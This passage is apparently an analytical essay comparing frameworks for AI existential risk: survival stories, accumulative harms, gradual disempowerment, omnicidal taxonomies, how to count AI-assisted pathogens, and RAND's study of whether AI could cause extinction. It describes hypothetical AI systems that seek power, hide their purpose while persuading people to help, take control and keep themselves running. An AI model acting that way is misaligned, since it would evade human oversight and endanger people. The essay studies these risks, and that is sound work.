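Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but they list four ways to survive, any of which would be enough. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, the systems' goals might lead them to leave us alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each way has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance that AI destroys humanity is 6.25%. It is 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Two people whose estimates for each way differ by a factor of nine can therefore differ by a factor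 of more than 6,000 on the chance that AI destroys humanity.

As with the five stages in the climate debate, we can infer little about the risk from the number of steps until we know whether humanity needs all of them to go well or just one.

Cappelen and colleagues' 6.25% describes something different from Carlsmith's 5%, although the numbers are close. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and include destruction by terrorists who misuse AI. They count humanity as destroyed if it dies out, nearly dies out, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices.

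### Many small harms and a last shock

Carlsmith's chain has an identifiable bad event in the middle, when AI systems seek power on a large scale. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts such *decisive* risks, in which an abrupt, large-scale event ends or cripples humanity, with *accumulative* ones. (Carlsmith fits the first group imperfectly, because the fifth premise allows many smaller failures to add up.)

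In the accumulative case, AI-generated falsehoods make people distrust the news and elections. Automated cyberattacks damage banks and hospitals, surveillance erodes citizens' trust in their governments, and automation puts many people out of work. Society could recover from any one of these, but together they weaken it so much that a modest shock spreads from one system to the next and civilization collapses permanently.

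If this is right, people who work on AI's present harms and people who worry about extinction are partly working on the same problem. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said that AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns are not as "existentially serious" as his own. Kasirzadeh thinks the two kinds of concern can be connected.

Kasirzadeh calls the final shock the "triggering event". If a trigger is the first event in a chain, though, there may be no single event that qualifies. Suppose a long power cut will bring down civilization only if its institutions have already taken 100 units of damage, and 30 separate AI-related harms have done four units each. Removing any single harm leaves 116 units, so none of the harms passes the but-for test. All 30 count as causes under the NESS test, because each is a necessary part of some group of 25 that reaches the threshold. A government would have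 to prevent at least six of them to keep the damage below the threshold.

The power cut passes the but-for test unless another shock would soon have had the same effect, which is likely in a world that fragile. Under a rule with a one-year attribution window, a judge would probably name the power cut as the cause and leave out AI.

The hypothesis depends on a threshold for collapse. Kasirzadeh suggests that researchers might look for it through historical precedents, expert opinion and constant monitoring, but leaves estimating it to other work. Without an estimate, nobody can say how close society is to collapse or put a date on the claim. Damage also accumulates only if it arrives faster than people repair it, and the hypothesis still needs an explanation of why the survivors would never rebuild.

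### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process that doesn't need a final shock. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives people influence even where they have few formal rights, because a strike or a mass refusal to fight can bring an institution to a halt. If AI systems do most of the work, institutions lose much of their reason to serve people.

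The process could happen in the economy, politics and culture at once, and each could speed up the others. Companies that earn most of their money from other automated companies could lobby for laws that suit them. A government that taxes those companies would have less need to please voters. AI systems might also write much of what people read, including arguments that these changes are progress. Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it, and the process doesn't require any AI system to disobey anyone.

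The trigger is hard to identify here. The first company to replace its staff with AI would be a poor candidate, since a competitor would have done the same within months. The general availability of cheap AI labour is a better one. It works by double prevention, removing the dependence on people that had been protecting them. The date is also unclear, because people could pass the point of no return while their incomes were still rising.

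Ryan Greenblatt, responding to the paper, doubted that this would happen if developers had learned to make AI systems that reliably and cheaply do what their users want. People could ask their own AI systems to warn them and protect their interests. Retired people also give some reason for doubt, since they do little paid work but often have considerable savings and political influence. But pensions and property depend on laws, and it isn't clear who would enforce those laws against institutions that no longer needed the public.

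Warnings may not be enough either. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem has kept growing. Carlsmith is writing about power-seeking AI, but the point applies at least as well when anyone who slows down loses business to someone who doesn't. Greenblatt's objection seems strong against the idea that people would fail to notice, but less so if they notice and fail to coordinate.

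In an October 2026 analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki give gradual disempowerment its own sequence, in which important decisions pass to AI systems, people lose meaningful influence, and then they lose every realistic way of regaining it. Delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule a system, replace it or change the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki also reject using one formula that multiplies AI's capability, autonomy and access for every pathway, because the relevant conditions differ between pathways.

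None of this implies extinction, but Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe how it might follow in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. In their story, robots gain legal rights and dominate the economy by the early 2030s. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and people no longer have the money or votes to stop it. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years, though nobody set out to kill humanity. The story explains how disempowerment could lead to extinction, which many accounts of disempowerment do not, but it assumes that people everywhere lose their land, wealth and political power within about a decade, a much less gradual change than those accounts describe.

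### Where does an AI-designed pathogen belong?

Suppose a small group designs a pathogen with the help of an AI system and releases it, and humanity dies out. Different researchers would put this extinction in different categories.

Carlsmith's estimate covers only AI systems that seek power themselves, so it would exclude a pathogen that people released with the help of AI. It would include the same pathogen if a misaligned system released it to seize power. RAND's 2024 assessment lists severe pandemics, including those resulting from synthetic biology, separately from AI. *Extinction of the human species* also names AI and engineered biology as separate technologies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* classifies catastrophes that people cause with AI as misuse, separately from takeovers by misaligned systems.

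Critch and Tsimerman sort AI-related extinctions by who, if anyone, meant to kill. They first separate the unintentional cases, then ask whether a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system intended the killing, and use the first category that fits. The small group would normally count as individuals. But if some people intend to kill part of the population and nearly everyone dies as a result, they treat the whole outcome as intentional. So if AI had played a part in the invented history, they might classify it under states, because the states that fought the war of 2030 presumably meant to kill people.

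These choices can change the totals a great deal. Suppose the risk of extinction is two percentage points from misaligned AI, one point from pathogens made without AI, and 1.5 points from pathogens made with its help. Counting the AI-assisted pathogens under AI gives totals of 3.5 points for AI and one for pathogens, while counting them under pathogens gives two points for AI and 2.5 for pathogens.

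| How researchers file AI-assisted pathogens | AI | Biology | AI misuse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the weapon | 2 | 2.5 | – | 4.5 |
| By the technology that helped to make it | 3.5 | 1 | – | 4.5 |
| In a category of their own | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Under both AI and biology | 3.5 | 2.5 | – | 6 |
| Under neither, because each field leaves them to the other | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |

The last row is the most worrying, since a third of the danger goes uncounted even though no one has made a mistake in their own field. A reader raised this problem in the comments on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, pointing out that a narrow definition lowers an estimate by moving risk into another category. The reader recommended giving a broader estimate alongside the narrow one.

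A Shapley value would split the 1.5 points between AI and biology, but someone deciding whether to restrict an AI system needs to know how much the system adds. If a group has a 2% chance of success without the system and a 3% chance with it, the system adds one percentage point, so only a third of the group's 3% chance is attributable to AI. That share would be close to 100% for a group that could not have begun without the system.

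### RAND's attempt to find a way

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

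The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The team could not rule out extinction through pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Warming from carbon dioxide would not be enough to cause extinction, but releasing enough of certain far stronger greenhouse gases could make all of Earth uninhabitable. The team considered this a true extinction threat, though according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

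In all three cases, an AI system would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose for long enough to succeed, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. It would need to run without maintenance because a social collapse would not kill everyone, and the system would have to keep acting after the power stations and data centres had lost their staff. Vermeer concludes that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident.

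The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the RAND study skipped an intermediate step, in which an AI system takes control. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system could likewise take control after killing very few people, and then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

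This is a good objection to RAND's scenario, in which AI tries to kill everyone while the world resists. One commenter replied that RAND had deliberately limited the study to methods of killing everyone, and that the critics were changing the question. The objection and the reply are both right, because whether AI could kill everyone while people fight back is a separate question from whether it could take control and later let everyone die. Anyone who argues for the second possibility also has to show that AI's control would last. Germany's occupation of the Netherlands, for example, ended within five years, with help from countries that Germany had not conquered.

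RAND's finding about intent is also limited to the three methods it studied. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of the vanishing farmland, the machines control physical systems and maintain themselves, but they don't need a goal of extinction or a secret plan. RAND does allow for one indirect route. According to The Sociable, RAND warns in the study, as it did in its 2024 assessment, that the survivors of a collapse might not withstand the next catastrophe. That catastrophe could come long after the AI system that caused the collapse had stopped working.
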